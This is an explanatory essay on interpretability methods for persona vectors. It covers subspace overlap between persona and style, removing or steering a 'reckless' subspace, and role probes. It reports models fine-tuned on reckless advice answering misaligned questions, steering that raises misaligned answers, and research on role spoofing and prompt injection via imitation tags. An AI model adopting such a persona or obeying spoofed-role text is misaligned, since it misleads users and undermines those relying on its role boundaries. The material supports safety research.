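$$\delta_{p,\ell} = \bar h^{+}_{p,\ell} - \bar h^{-}_{p,\ell}$$

Suppose someone asks where to put their savings and the neutral answer is "Spread the money across several funds." The model reads that sentence twice, once attributed to a dangerously reckless writer and once to a careful one. Its length, register and layout are the same both times. In the ordinary persona-vector pipeline, the model writes a separate response under each prompt, so the wording can change along with the character.

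The description can still affect the answer's activations because attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, gives each token access to earlier ones. The difference vector therefore reflects information from the description that carried over into the model's processing of the answer.

Nadaf did this in four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), with 12 questions per domain and a different pair of descriptions for each question. Each of the middle 24 of the model's 48 layers gave one difference vector per question, making 288 vectors of 5,120 numbers per domain. These amount to far fewer than 288 independent observations because they come from only 12 pairs of descriptions. Neighbouring layers are also likely to give similar differences, since each layer adds to the same running sum.

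Twelve descriptions of recklessness may not all shift the activations in the same direction, so a single average could lose information. Nadaf instead applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for. The first four directions define each domain's subspace, which contains all their combinations. To find a persona core common to the domains, Nadaf pooled the sixteen directions from the four subspaces and kept the top eight from a second decomposition. This core captures between 89% (code) and 94% (sports) of each domain's own subspace.

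The same steps produced a style core from opposed descriptions of how the writer writes, and a topic core from descriptions that framed the subject differently.

### Measuring the overlap of two subspaces

Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one, spanning two subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. Their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_F^2$$

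The matrix $A^{\top}B$ contains the cosine between each direction in $A$ and each direction in $B$. The squared Frobenius norm sums the squares of these entries, and dividing by $k$ gives a result between 0, for subspaces at right angles, and 1, for identical ones. The result doesn't depend on which perpendicular directions the researcher picks to span each subspace.

When each subspace has a single direction, $A^{\top}B$ is the cosine between the two directions, and the overlap is its square. Two directions 45° apart have a cosine of 0.71 but an overlap of 0.5, and an overlap of 0.182 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.43. With more directions, the overlap is the average squared cosine of the $k$ principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions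 orthogonal to those already chosen in their own subspaces.

Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of $k/d$. The $d$ squared coordinates of a random direction of length one add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. We can choose the coordinate axes so that $k$ of them are the directions of $A$, so on average a share $k/d$ of the random direction's squared length falls inside $A$. This holds for every direction in $B$, and the overlap is the average over them. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025), a paper on the curvature of neural networks' training losses, proves the same result with projection matrices.

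The baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Two random planes in three-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 2/3. Even a floor and a wall overlap by 1/2, because they share the line where they meet. In 5,120 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.00078 for four directions and 0.0016 for eight.

### Persona compared with style and topic

Nadaf first measured how similar each kind of contrast was from one domain to another. Four domains make six pairs:

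| Contrast | Mean overlap between domains | Lowest and highest pair | Typical angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | 0.513 | 0.479, 0.545 | 45° |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.773, 0.829 | 25° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.413, 0.495 | 50° |

The persona figure is 657 times the random expectation, the ratio given in the preprint's abstract. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the same calculation gives about 580 for topic and over 1,000 for style. Activations from real text probably occupy a small part of the available space, so almost any two contrasts built the same way will exceed the random expectation by a wide margin. The result still shows that the reckless–careful difference is partly the same in medicine, finance, sports and code.

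An earlier version of the experiment overstated how consistent style was across domains. It used a single formal–casual pair in every domain, so the style subspace had close to one real direction and was nearly identical everywhere. Nadaf replaced the pair with 12 distinct style contrasts, to match the 12 persona descriptions. The leading direction then accounted for roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the differences for both persona and style, so the two contrasts were similarly narrow. Style still overlapped more between domains than persona did.

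The style contrast is more stable across domains than the persona contrast, but this isn't necessarily evidence against the persona subspace. Overlap between domains measures only how much a contrast depends on subject matter. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whether the subject is a knee injury or a tax return, while reckless medical advice and reckless code have less in common.

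A simplified case illustrates why these figures can't show whether persona is a kind of style. Suppose style is one direction, identical in all four domains, and each domain has one persona direction, 45° from each of the others. The self-overlaps are then 1 for style and 0.5 for persona. They would be the same whether the persona directions have the style direction in common, which gives each an overlap of 0.71 with style, or share a direction at right angles to style, which gives each an overlap of 0.

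Comparing persona directly with style distinguishes these cases. The persona core overlaps with the style core by 0.182 and with the topic core by 0.097. If the persona contrast were only a style contrast, its overlap with style should have been much higher. Nadaf had decided in advance to count persona as distinct if its overlap with style was below 0.30 and its overlap between domains was more than twice as large. The overlap between domains was 2.8 times as large.

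Nadaf also ran a permutation test, which shuffled the persona and style labels among the eight domain subspaces and rebuilt both cores each time. The real overlap was about as low as any the shuffling produced ($p = 0.015$). Eight subspaces can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so $p$ could hardly have been smaller. The test is also easy to pass because it only checks whether persona and style are interchangeable, so even a persona subspace that was half style could pass.

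### How much style an overlap of 0.182 leaves

The persona and style cores overlap about 117 times as much as random subspaces would, so the overlap is not due to chance. Nadaf acknowledges this and explains it by saying that a reckless author writes somewhat differently from a careful one. The preprint emphasizes that 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. By the same measure, however, the persona subspace from one domain lies on average 49% outside the persona subspace from another, so the 82% is better compared with 49% than with zero. Persona overlaps with style about a third as much as it overlaps with itself in a different domain (18% versus 51%). This comparison is rough because the self-overlap uses four directions per domain, while the overlap with style uses the pooled cores of eight.

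The overlap is also uneven across the eight directions, which the average doesn't show. An average of 0.182 means that the eight squared cosines add up to 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. No squared cosine can exceed 1, so at least two directions must contribute, and if two account for nearly all of the total, they average about 0.7. The cores therefore appear to have about two directions largely in common and to be almost unrelated in the rest.

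A persona score uses one direction, not all eight, so an overlap of 0.182 doesn't mean that 18% of the score is style. Most of that direction's squared length could fall inside the style core, or hardly any, depending on whether it lies in the part of the persona core shared with style. To measure the overlap for a particular persona vector $v$, the researcher has to scale it to length one and compute $\lVert B^{\top}v\rVert^2$ for the style core $B$. Even this measures only the vector's orientation. A large change in a text's style can shift the score more than a slight change in persona, even when $v$ is mostly outside the style core.

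A second measurement in the same preprint separates persona from style much less well. On a different set of prompts, the separation scores are 1.65 for persona, 1.62 for style, 0.41 for topic and 0.05 for a random contrast. Nadaf uses these scores only to rank the contrasts and relies on the overlap between cores to tell persona from style. That is reasonable, since two contrasts can be equally strong and still point in different directions. The scores do suggest that the model responds about as strongly to being told how someone writes as to being told what sort of person they are.

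### Removing and adding the persona subspace

A subspace can be distinct from style and still have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Nadaf built a version of the persona subspace separately at layers 18, 24 and 30, and fixed it before training any of the experiment's models.

Nadaf first intervened during further training on reckless financial advice, subtracting the part of the activations that lay in the persona subspace at every training step. The subtraction was switched off before the model was tested. A judge model rated 27.7% of answers to broad questions as misaligned without the intervention, and none of 2,100 answers with it. Subtracting a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%.

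The second intervention added the subspace's leading direction to the model's activations as it generated text, without changing its training. As the added vector grew from 10% to 30% of a typical activation's length, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers over that range.

These random controls are weaker than they look because a random subspace of 5,120 dimensions contains very little of what the model is computing. The persona subspace contains much more, so removing it is a larger disturbance. Nadaf points this out but did not run a control that removed an equally active subspace. All three training runs also used the same random subspace.

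The intervention also removed the behaviour that the training was meant to instil. The ordinary model gave reckless advice in 90% of its answers to financial questions, and the model trained without the persona subspace gave it in none. Nadaf had required the rate to stay within five percentage points of the ordinary model's. The failure is hard to interpret because the judge's alignment rating determines both outcomes, so anything that raises the rating everywhere will remove both kinds of bad answer. The subtraction may have prevented a misaligned disposition from forming, or it may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. Testing whether the model could still write a convincing villain would help to distinguish these explanations. Nadaf had such a test but didn't use it on this model.

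Removing the subspace only after training, while the model wrote its answers, had a smaller effect. It lowered misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. In a separate study of Qwen2.5 models, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that removing a persona direction lowered misalignment from 21% to 10%. Persona directions therefore seem to affect behaviour in more than one experiment, although both experiments used the same family of models.

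These results don't test the role of style directly, because Nadaf compared the persona subspace with random ones and never removed or added the style core. The injected direction could be one of the two or so that persona and style share, and the shared part could account for some of the effect. To test this, one experiment could remove the style core during training to see whether misalignment still develops. Another could remove only the part of the persona subspace orthogonal to the style core to see whether that is enough to prevent misalignment.

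Nadaf ran the equivalent experiment for the assistant direction, which is the model's direction for its default assistant character. The persona subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with this direction, so removing the subspace might simply have made the model less like an assistant. After Nadaf took the assistant direction out of the subspace, removing the rest still reduced misalignment to zero.

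### What identical words do not control

Identical words rule out one explanation of the difference vectors, that the two texts were written differently. Several other explanations remain.

The model reads the reply but doesn't choose it, and dispositions show in choices, such as whether to recommend the risky fund. Nadaf acknowledges that a difference in activations doesn't show that the model would act on the description. *As X, Do Y* (2026), a study of how persona and task instructions combine, raises a similar concern about its own measure. It compares the model's next-token predictions over a fixed text, and calls this "useful but indirect", since a persona should also change what the model talks about. The study also has the model write 80 tokens freely under each of 24 combinations of persona and task. It then looks for words that suit the persona, such as "single point of failure"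 for an engineer and "feel heard" for a counsellor. This is closer to behaviour, but vocabulary is part of style, so the check brings back the ambiguity between persona and style that the fixed text was meant to remove.

The fixed reply may also suit one description better than the other. Nadaf's neutral replies came from a well-behaved model, so most of them were presumably sensible. Sensible advice is unsurprising from a careful writer and odd from a reckless one. Part of the difference vector could therefore represent the mismatch between description and text. A researcher could check this by repeating the procedure with a reckless reply, again identical in both passes. The mismatch would now be on the careful side. If $P$ is the effect of the described character and $M$ the effect of the mismatch, and both are about equally strong for the two replies, then

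$$\delta_{\text{sensible}} \approx P + M, \qquad \delta_{\text{reckless}} \approx P - M$$

and averaging the two vectors leaves $P$. Comparing the early and late parts of a long reply would also be informative, because the model has more evidence about the real writer as it reads on, and the description may count for less.

The replies match token for token, but the system prompts also differ in wording, and attention can carry traces of the word "reckless" forward whether or not the model represents the speaker's character. Nadaf matched the descriptions in length and put them into a shared sentence, which reduces the differences but does not remove them. If similar adjectives recur in all four domains, they could also account for some of the 0.513 overlap between domains, much as the single formal–casual pair had inflated the result for style. Using different adjectives in each domain would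 test this, as would replacing the character adjectives with descriptions of what the writer has done ("lost three clients' savings on one bet").

A stricter control would use the same words in both prompts and change only whom they describe. One prompt could have a careful adviser answering a reckless investor, and the other a reckless adviser answering a careful investor. If the difference vectors largely disappeared, the original result would have come from the words alone. If they persisted, the model must represent which person is careful and which is reckless. But the investor's description changes too, so the vectors would still reflect both people's characters.

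The most important limitation for persona scores is that the style core represents *described* style. Nadaf built it by the same procedure, so the model read one neutral reply after being told that its writer was formal, and again after being told that its writer was casual. The reply itself stayed the same, so the 0.182 is an overlap between two kinds of description. A persona score usually goes wrong because of *written* style, such as bullet points, short sentences or pirate speech in the text itself. Described and written style may well share directions, since a model told to expect casual writing is presumably preparing to predict it. But these results don't show how much they share, and persona could overlap with written style either more or less than it does with described style.

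Measuring written style would take the opposite arrangement, with the system prompt fixed and the reply rewritten. A researcher could write a formal and a casual version of each of 12 replies, keeping the advice the same, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. Repeating this for other style contrasts would give a subspace for written style, which the researcher could compare with the persona core using the overlap formula. The two versions wouldn't match token by token, so someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the advice.

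All of the overlap results come from one preprint, which tested one model with one set of descriptions. Nadaf gives no confidence interval for 0.182, arguing that it follows exactly from the recorded activations. That is true for these prompts, but another researcher's 12 descriptions of a reckless writer would give a different number, and there is no estimate of how different. Nadaf concedes that constructing either persona or style differently could move the boundary between them. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the results don't show whether the persona subspace comes from pretraining. The overlap is good evidence that persona and style descriptions can have separable effects on activations, but fairly weak evidence of how separable those effects are in general.

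### Rereading the replies behind a shift

The same idea can help with a score that has already moved. The chatbot from the earlier invented example scored 2.0 before its customer rewrote the system prompt and 0.1 afterwards. The researcher has both prompts and both sets of replies, and can have the model read each set of replies after each prompt. No new writing is needed:

| | Old replies | New replies |
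| --- | --- | --- |
| Old prompt | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| New prompt | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Two of these scores are the originals, and the other two come from swapping the replies. Changing only the prompt lowers the score by 0.3 or 0.5, depending on which replies are kept, for an average of 0.4. Changing only the replies lowers it by 1.4 or 1.6, for an average of 1.5. The 0.4 drop can't come from how the replies are written, since they stay the same. It could come from how the model represents the speaker or from the wording of the new prompt.

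The text effect of 1.5 may combine changes in style and disposition, because the new replies are in pirate speech but may also be colder in what they offer the customer. A model that has become colder will mostly show it in its replies, which this comparison counts as an effect of the text, so a small prompt effect doesn't prove that the persona stayed the same. To separate the effects of style and disposition, the researcher still needs replies in which the two vary independently, as in the factorial design.

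Conversations can take the place of system prompts. Lu and colleagues compared coding conversations with therapy-like ones. A researcher could take one short reply that fits either setting, such as "Let's take this one step at a time. What happened just before it went wrong?", and have the model read it at the end of both kinds of conversation. If the reply scored lower after the therapy-like conversations, its style could not be the reason. However, the earlier messages from the assistant and the distressed user would still differ in wording and subject from those in the coding conversations.

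## Separating speaker role from how the text sounds

A persona score can also change because the scored text comes from a different speaker. User messages and assistant replies have different role labels, but people and models also write differently, so a difference in scores could come from the label or the writing style. Separating these causes starts with understanding how a model tracks who is speaking.

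### Role tags

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one string of tokens. Software divides the string with role tags, which mark the start and end of each message and name the speaker's role. The tags usually contain special tokens that only the software can insert. If a user types the same characters, the model receives them as ordinary text. A model could therefore identify every speaker from the most recent real tag.

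Ordinary training doesn't force a model to identify speakers by their role tags. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model can also go by content, since short instructions usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. In normal conversations the tags and the content agree, so a model that relies on either identifies nearly every speaker correctly.

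Real chats are poor training data for a role probe because each role's tags nearly always come with the same kind of writing. Text inside user tags is mostly questions, and text inside assistant tags is mostly explanations, so a classifier trained to tell user tokens from assistant tokens could do well by detecting only questions. Adding more real chats wouldn't expose this flaw, because they would follow the same pattern.

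### Wrapping one text in five tags

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by putting identical text inside every role's tags. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two collections of web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool, for a total of about 1.28 million tokens per model. Reasoning is a channel of the assistant's output, but the probe treats it as a role because it has its own tags. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, would appear once as a user's message and once as the model's private reasoning.

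At each layer they trained a multinomial logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role and turns an activation $h$ into probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\langle w_r, h\rangle + b_r}}{\sum_{q} e^{\langle w_q, h\rangle + b_q}}$$

The probe's data excluded the activations of the tags themselves, so the probe had to detect the traces a tag leaves in the activations of the text after it. A token's reasoning score is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role, and the user, assistant, tool and system scores are defined the same way.

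A passage's position could also have indicated its role. In some models the final answer always follows a block of reasoning, so it starts later in the string. Ye and colleagues filled that block with random text and put matching filler before the other roles' passages, so all the copies started at similar positions.

To be accepted, a probe also had to identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. This guards against probes that work only on web text. However, tags and style agree in real conversations, so a probe that responded partly to style would pass the check more easily.

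### Scores on ordinary conversations

The first test used a two-turn chat about growing tomatoes, written by a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Ye and colleagues scored it with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for the role it originally had:

| Original text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
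| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Changing the tags hardly affected the scores, although the probe had learned to detect nothing but tags. The reasoning text had a user score of only 2% inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to writing style, but the passage's content also identifies its speaker. It begins "The user wants a concise yet informative answer", which a user would be unlikely to write about themselves. A person reading the untagged transcript would assign the same roles. The order of the messages also helps, since answers tend to follow questions.

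They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, keeping the human messages from two public collections and having each model write its own replies. This time they compared correct tags with a version that put the whole conversation inside tool tags:

| Model | User text, correct tags | User text, tool tags | Assistant text, correct tags | Assistant text, tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
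| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

User text kept a user score of 76–88% under the wrong tags, and its tool score never reached 20%. The tags still lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points. Differences near 100% look smaller in percentages than in odds. For gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7% to 87.6% is a drop in odds from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The averages don't show whether the tool tags lowered the score slightly on every token or reversed it on about one token in eight.

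The experiment also changed more than the label, because wrapping a whole conversation in one pair of tags removes the boundaries between turns and leaves much of the text hundreds of tokens away from the only remaining tag. Changing the tags around a single message would better test how much a nearby label matters.

Other models may rely less on content. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that the content pointed to the wrong speaker. In another, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation tags. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation tags. Asking a model a question is different from probing its activations, but the results suggest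 that researchers should test how much tags matter in each model they study.

### Position in the conversation

Ye and colleagues also found that the system score depends heavily on how early a token comes. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt at token 100 with its correct tags. The system score was near 100% for untagged text at the very start, then fell almost steadily. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

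Ye and colleagues shuffled the turns, so this effect of position can't come from the way people open conversations. It also can't come from the probe's training data, where position carried no information about role. The most likely explanation is that the model has learned to associate early text with system prompts, which nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues tested only this model for the effect and note that training on system prompts varies a lot between models.

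A persona score could change with a reply's position in the conversation. If the score falls between the second reply and the twentieth, part of the fall may come from position. A researcher can check this by placing the same neutral reply at both points and comparing its scores.

### Whether tags and style share one feature

Ye and colleagues conclude from the tomato conversation that the model has a single internal feature meaning "this is my reasoning", which both reasoning tags and reasoning-like writing activate. In a footnote, they qualify this to the much weaker claim that the feature is the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

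Let $t$ be the change that a tag makes to an activation and $y$ the change that a style makes. A probe with direction $w$ registers only $\langle t, w\rangle$ and $\langle y, w\rangle$. Take three dimensions, with

$$w = (1,0,0), \qquad t = (3,4,0), \qquad y = (3,0,4)$$

Both changes raise the raw score by 3, so the probe can't distinguish them. But the cosine between the two changes is only $9/25 = 0.36$, and 64% of each one's squared length lies outside the probe's direction. Later layers could use the second coordinate to detect the tag and the third to detect the style, and respond to them differently.

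A replication suggests that much of the style change lies outside the probe's directions. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mogford reports rebuilding the probes for gpt-oss-20b and comparing reasoning-style passages with plainer rewordings of them. About 95% of the difference in activations lay outside the role probe's subspace. This is limited evidence against a shared feature, because rewording a passage also changes many things unrelated to role. The role subspace also has only four dimensions out of thousands, so if the 95% refers to squared length, the remaining 5% is many times what would be expected by chance. The comparison used only 16 prompts.

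In a reply to the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not the vector that causes the model's behaviour. Attempts to find a causal direction have had mixed results. Mogford's steering along the probe's direction had little effect, but so did steering along a direction built to change the behaviour, which made the test uninformative. A commenter from the paper's side said the effect sizes in a later post, *steering role confusion*, appeared significant.

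At least two other explanations fit the tomato results. One is that the direction may represent what kind of text the model expects next. A reasoning tag and a paragraph that already sounds like reasoning both make more reasoning likely, so both would raise the score even if the model tracked the speaker separately.

The other explanation is the probe's training. Web text varies in style, but little of it sounds like a model thinking aloud, so training on it didn't push the probe to ignore that difference. The probe must also divide 100% among the roles it was trained on, with no option for "none of these", so untagged text that resembles reasoning slightly more than anything else can get a high reasoning score. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations made of random tokens and found them much better than single-message probes at detecting when a model had mistaken one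 speaker for another. But random tokens have no style, so this training doesn't teach a probe to ignore style either. For that, the training set would need questions, explanations and reasoning inside every role's tags.

Probes seem able to detect a text's role even when its surface form changes. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarise, and was either in quotation marks or not. They trained a probe on prompts in which quotation marks accompanied one role, then tested it on prompts in which they accompanied the other. AUROC was 0.924 for a Qwen model and 0.918 for a Llama model, while a classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. Every prompt was a user message, so "role" here means the command's place in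 the task. The probe could also have relied on the words "execute" and "summarise", although it still worked on phrasings it hadn't seen. The result shows that models can represent how a piece of text is meant separately from how it looks, but not that they represent speaker-role tags separately from style.

Comparing $t$ and $y$ directly would test the claim better than another probe score. A researcher could get $t$ by changing the tags around fixed text, get $y$ by rewriting the text inside fixed tags, and compute the cosine between the two.

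### A user direction in simulated conversations

Developers often test assistants with user simulators, language models that play the customer. These simulators tend to be too patient and cooperative, as if the assistant were still speaking. Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for this bias in activations, mainly those of Qwen 3.5 9B, in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026).

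They drew 720 real dialogues, 30 from each of 24 kinds of conversation, and had the model write a reflection on each one from the user's perspective and then from the assistant's. They used three phrasings of the instruction and discarded reflections that a judge model classified as not representing the assigned perspective. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection, subtracted the assistant version from the user version, and averaged the differences.

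Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so its topic mostly cancels out. Written style should matter little too, because at the first token the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the reflection. The instructions still differ. The model wrote both reflections as its own output, so the vector doesn't measure the difference between user tags and assistant tags. It is closer to a persona vector for the character "user" than to a role probe.

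Steering with the vector changed both style and behaviour. Jeong and colleagues gave the model 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write a request for help with each. A judge rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. Adding the vector at 30% of the activation's length raised the average rating from about 1.5 to between 3.4 and 3.8, depending on the run. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. Some of the brevity came from repeating the wording of the goal.

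In a separate test, the model read real dialogues and predicted when the user would give up. With steering, it predicted an early exit in 67% of dialogues, up from 48%. Its predictions matched the real moment only slightly more often, at most 5.9% of the time compared with 4.4% without steering. Predicted early exits also rose from 27% to 56% in dialogues where the assistant had fully met the user's request. The vector therefore seems to make the model more likely to leave in general, not more sensitive to the assistant's mistakes.

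Jeong and colleagues also compared the vector with directions for 20 assistant-like traits, which were built using the method of Lu and colleagues. Most cosines were negative, with "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" among the most opposed, but all were modest in size. A model writing as a user will therefore tend to score somewhat lower on those traits, even if it was asked to write as a user.

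The score follows writing more closely than behaviour. Across 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations, projection onto the user vector had a correlation of 0.52 with how similar the simulator's writing was to the real student's, and 0.20 with how similar their ways of interacting were. Controlling for response length reduced these correlations to 0.38 and 0.15. In another set of conversations, a detailed description of the user's writing style, meant to make the simulation more realistic, lowered the average projection from −1.69 to −1.80.

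The projection also fell as conversations went on, under all four kinds of prompt that Jeong and colleagues tried. They connect this with persona drift, in which the model slips back towards the assistant persona. That is plausible, but later messages also differ in position and in what remains to be said. Jeong and colleagues didn't place the same message early and late in a conversation, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to position.

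### Scoring a persona by speaker

These results suggest that a researcher computing persona scores should start by scoring each speaker's tokens separately and leaving out the tags. Suppose that assistant tokens average 2.0 throughout a conversation and user tokens average −1.0. If the user starts writing longer messages, so that the assistant's share of the text falls from 80% in the first half to 50% in the second, the overall average falls from 1.4 to 0.5, though neither speaker's score has changed.

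Each role then needs its own baseline. Ye and colleagues give a reason to expect different ones: standard chat training doesn't train the model to predict user tokens, so activations there only have to help with later text, while assistant activations must also produce the next word. The researcher can put the same neutral passages inside each role's tags, at several positions, and record the mean $\mu_{r,k}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{r,k}$ of the persona score for role $r$ in position band $k$. A new score $s$ then becomes

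$$z = \frac{s - \mu_{r,k}}{\sigma_{r,k}}$$

The neutral baseline removes the average effect of the tags and the position but leaves in the way users typically write, so it suits comparisons between roles. A baseline from ordinary user messages would also remove users' typical style, which suits testing whether a message is unusual for a user.

The tag-swap test measures the effect of the label on the passages of interest. The researcher takes a user message and an assistant reply and scores each under both sets of tags, keeping the preceding text and the position the same. The swap needs the model's real special tokens, because typed imitations are ordinary text. With invented scores, this gives a small factorial design:

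| | User tags | Assistant tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Assistant's reply | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The original gap, from −0.6 to 2.0, is 2.6. Changing the tags raises the score by 0.4 or 0.5, an average of 0.45, and changing the text raises it by 2.1 or 2.2, an average of 2.15. The tags therefore account for about 17% of the gap. The rest comes from the text, through style, disposition or both.

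A small tag effect is hard to interpret without checking whether the new tag changed which speaker the model represents. In the four models that Ye and colleagues tested, user text mostly kept its user score under tool tags. If the same happens here, the swap has changed only the label, and the persona score might still respond to a change of speaker that the model did represent. The researcher can run a role probe on the swapped passage, or ask the model who sent it, as Edelman and colleagues did. Short, neutral passages such as "That makes sense" are more likely to take on the role that the tag gives them. In their online write-up, Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text were easy to separate with a linear probe in every model they tried, but that reasoning text often wasn't. A role probe may therefore be a poor check when a swap involves reasoning tags.

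Swapping tags can also produce an odd conversation, such as one with two user messages in a row. Making the same swap with a neutral passage shows how much of the change comes from the oddity.

### Whose character a score on user text describes

A cruel message from a user might score high on an "evil" vector because of its wording, the model's impression of the user, or a change in the model's own persona. A chat model's activations carry information about the user's age, gender and education, so they quite possibly also carry an impression of the user's character.

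To test whether the model's own persona has changed, the researcher can follow the cruel message and a kind one with the same prewritten reply, and score only the reply. If the user tokens score 1.8 after cruelty and 0.2 after kindness, but the reply scores 0.3 and 0.2, the high score reflects the user's message and the assistant's persona has barely changed. If the reply after the cruel message scores 1.2, the model's persona may have shifted, but traces of the cruel wording could also have carried over into the reply's score.

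Separating the user's character from the words requires a different comparison. The same cruel sentence can appear as the user's own remark or as a quote from the user's boss that upset the user. If both versions score 1.8, the vector is measuring the words. If the quoted version scores much lower, the model probably distinguishes a cruel user from one who has been treated cruelly.

Scoring only assistant tokens doesn't fully establish whose character the score describes, because an assistant can write in other voices. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features, to compare a model answering as itself, playing an assigned character and narrating a story. Role-played characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant that characters in stories lacked. A high score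 on an "evil" vector for a villain's line in a story may therefore be weak evidence about the assistant telling the story. The narration around that line would be a better place to measure the assistant's own persona.

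## Comparing scores across output channels

Even when only the assistant's tokens are scored, they may include reasoning, final answers and tool calls, which are instructions for software to run a search or edit a file. A persona score averaged over all of these tokens can fall simply because the model reasoned for longer.

In an invented example, final-answer tokens average 2.0 on a persona vector and reasoning tokens average 0.5, both before and after an update to the model. Answers make up 80% of the output before the update and 30% after it. The pooled score goes from

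$$0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.70 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

The drop of 0.75 looks like a change of character, but neither channel's score has changed.

### Separating the mix from the scores

Let $w_c$ be channel $c$'s share of the output tokens and $s_c$ its average score, so that the pooled score is $S = \sum_c w_c s_c$. The change in $S$ between two conditions splits exactly into two parts:

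$$\Delta S = \underbrace{\sum_c \bar w_c\, \Delta s_c}_{\text{within channels}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \bar s_c\, \Delta w_c}_{\text{change of mix}}$$

A bar means the average of the two conditions' values. In the example, the within-channel part is zero and the part due to the change of mix is $2.0 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$.

Suppose instead that the answers' score had also fallen, from 2.0 to 1.6. The pooled score would then drop by 0.87, with 0.22 due to the lower answer score and 0.65 due to the change in mix. A change in mix can even reverse the direction of the pooled change. If both channels' scores had risen by 0.2, the pooled score would still have fallen from 1.70 to 1.15.

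A standardised score avoids this by using the same shares $w^*_c$ in both conditions:

$$S^* = \sum_c w^*_c\, s_c$$

With equal shares, the original example scores 1.25 before and after, and the version with lower-scoring answers falls from 1.25 to 1.05. That fall of 0.20 depends on the choice of shares, and would be 0.32 with answers at 80% and 0.12 with answers at 30%. If answers fell by 0.4 and reasoning rose by 0.4, the standardised score would fall with answers at 80% and rise with answers at 30%. It is therefore best to report each channel's score alongside the standardised one. When one condition has no reasoning, only the answers can be compared.

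A change in the proportion of reasoning to answer text can be an effect of the persona change rather than contamination. A more anxious character might check its work more often and so reason for longer, which would make reasoning length a mediator of the persona's effect on the score. But token counts measure reasoning length directly, so there is little reason to include it in the persona score.

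### Different baselines for reasoning and answers

Reasoning and answers are likely to score differently even when the persona is the same. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that training shapes answers for people to read, while reasoning only has to help produce the answer. Rewarding only the answer puts no particular constraint on how the reasoning is written.

Qwen3-8B can respond with or without a thinking phase. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) averaged its layer-20 activations over its output on competition maths problems in each mode. The two averages were 11.31° apart, and the vector between them had a length of 15.43. If a persona vector of length one had a cosine of only 0.1 with that difference, the average persona scores in the two modes would differ by about 1.5, even with no change of persona.

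Splitting the output at the end-of-thinking tag may not fully separate thinking from answers. Liu and Honavar also trained the model in its non-thinking mode with reinforcement learning. After 500 steps, the average activation of its non-thinking output had moved by 66% of the original gap, mainly towards the thinking average, which itself had moved by only 10%. The responses also contained more phrases typical of reasoning. Comparing answer scores before and after this training would therefore partly mean comparing ordinary answers with thinking aloud. Counting such phrases in the answers would reveal the problem, and a regression could then adjust for them.

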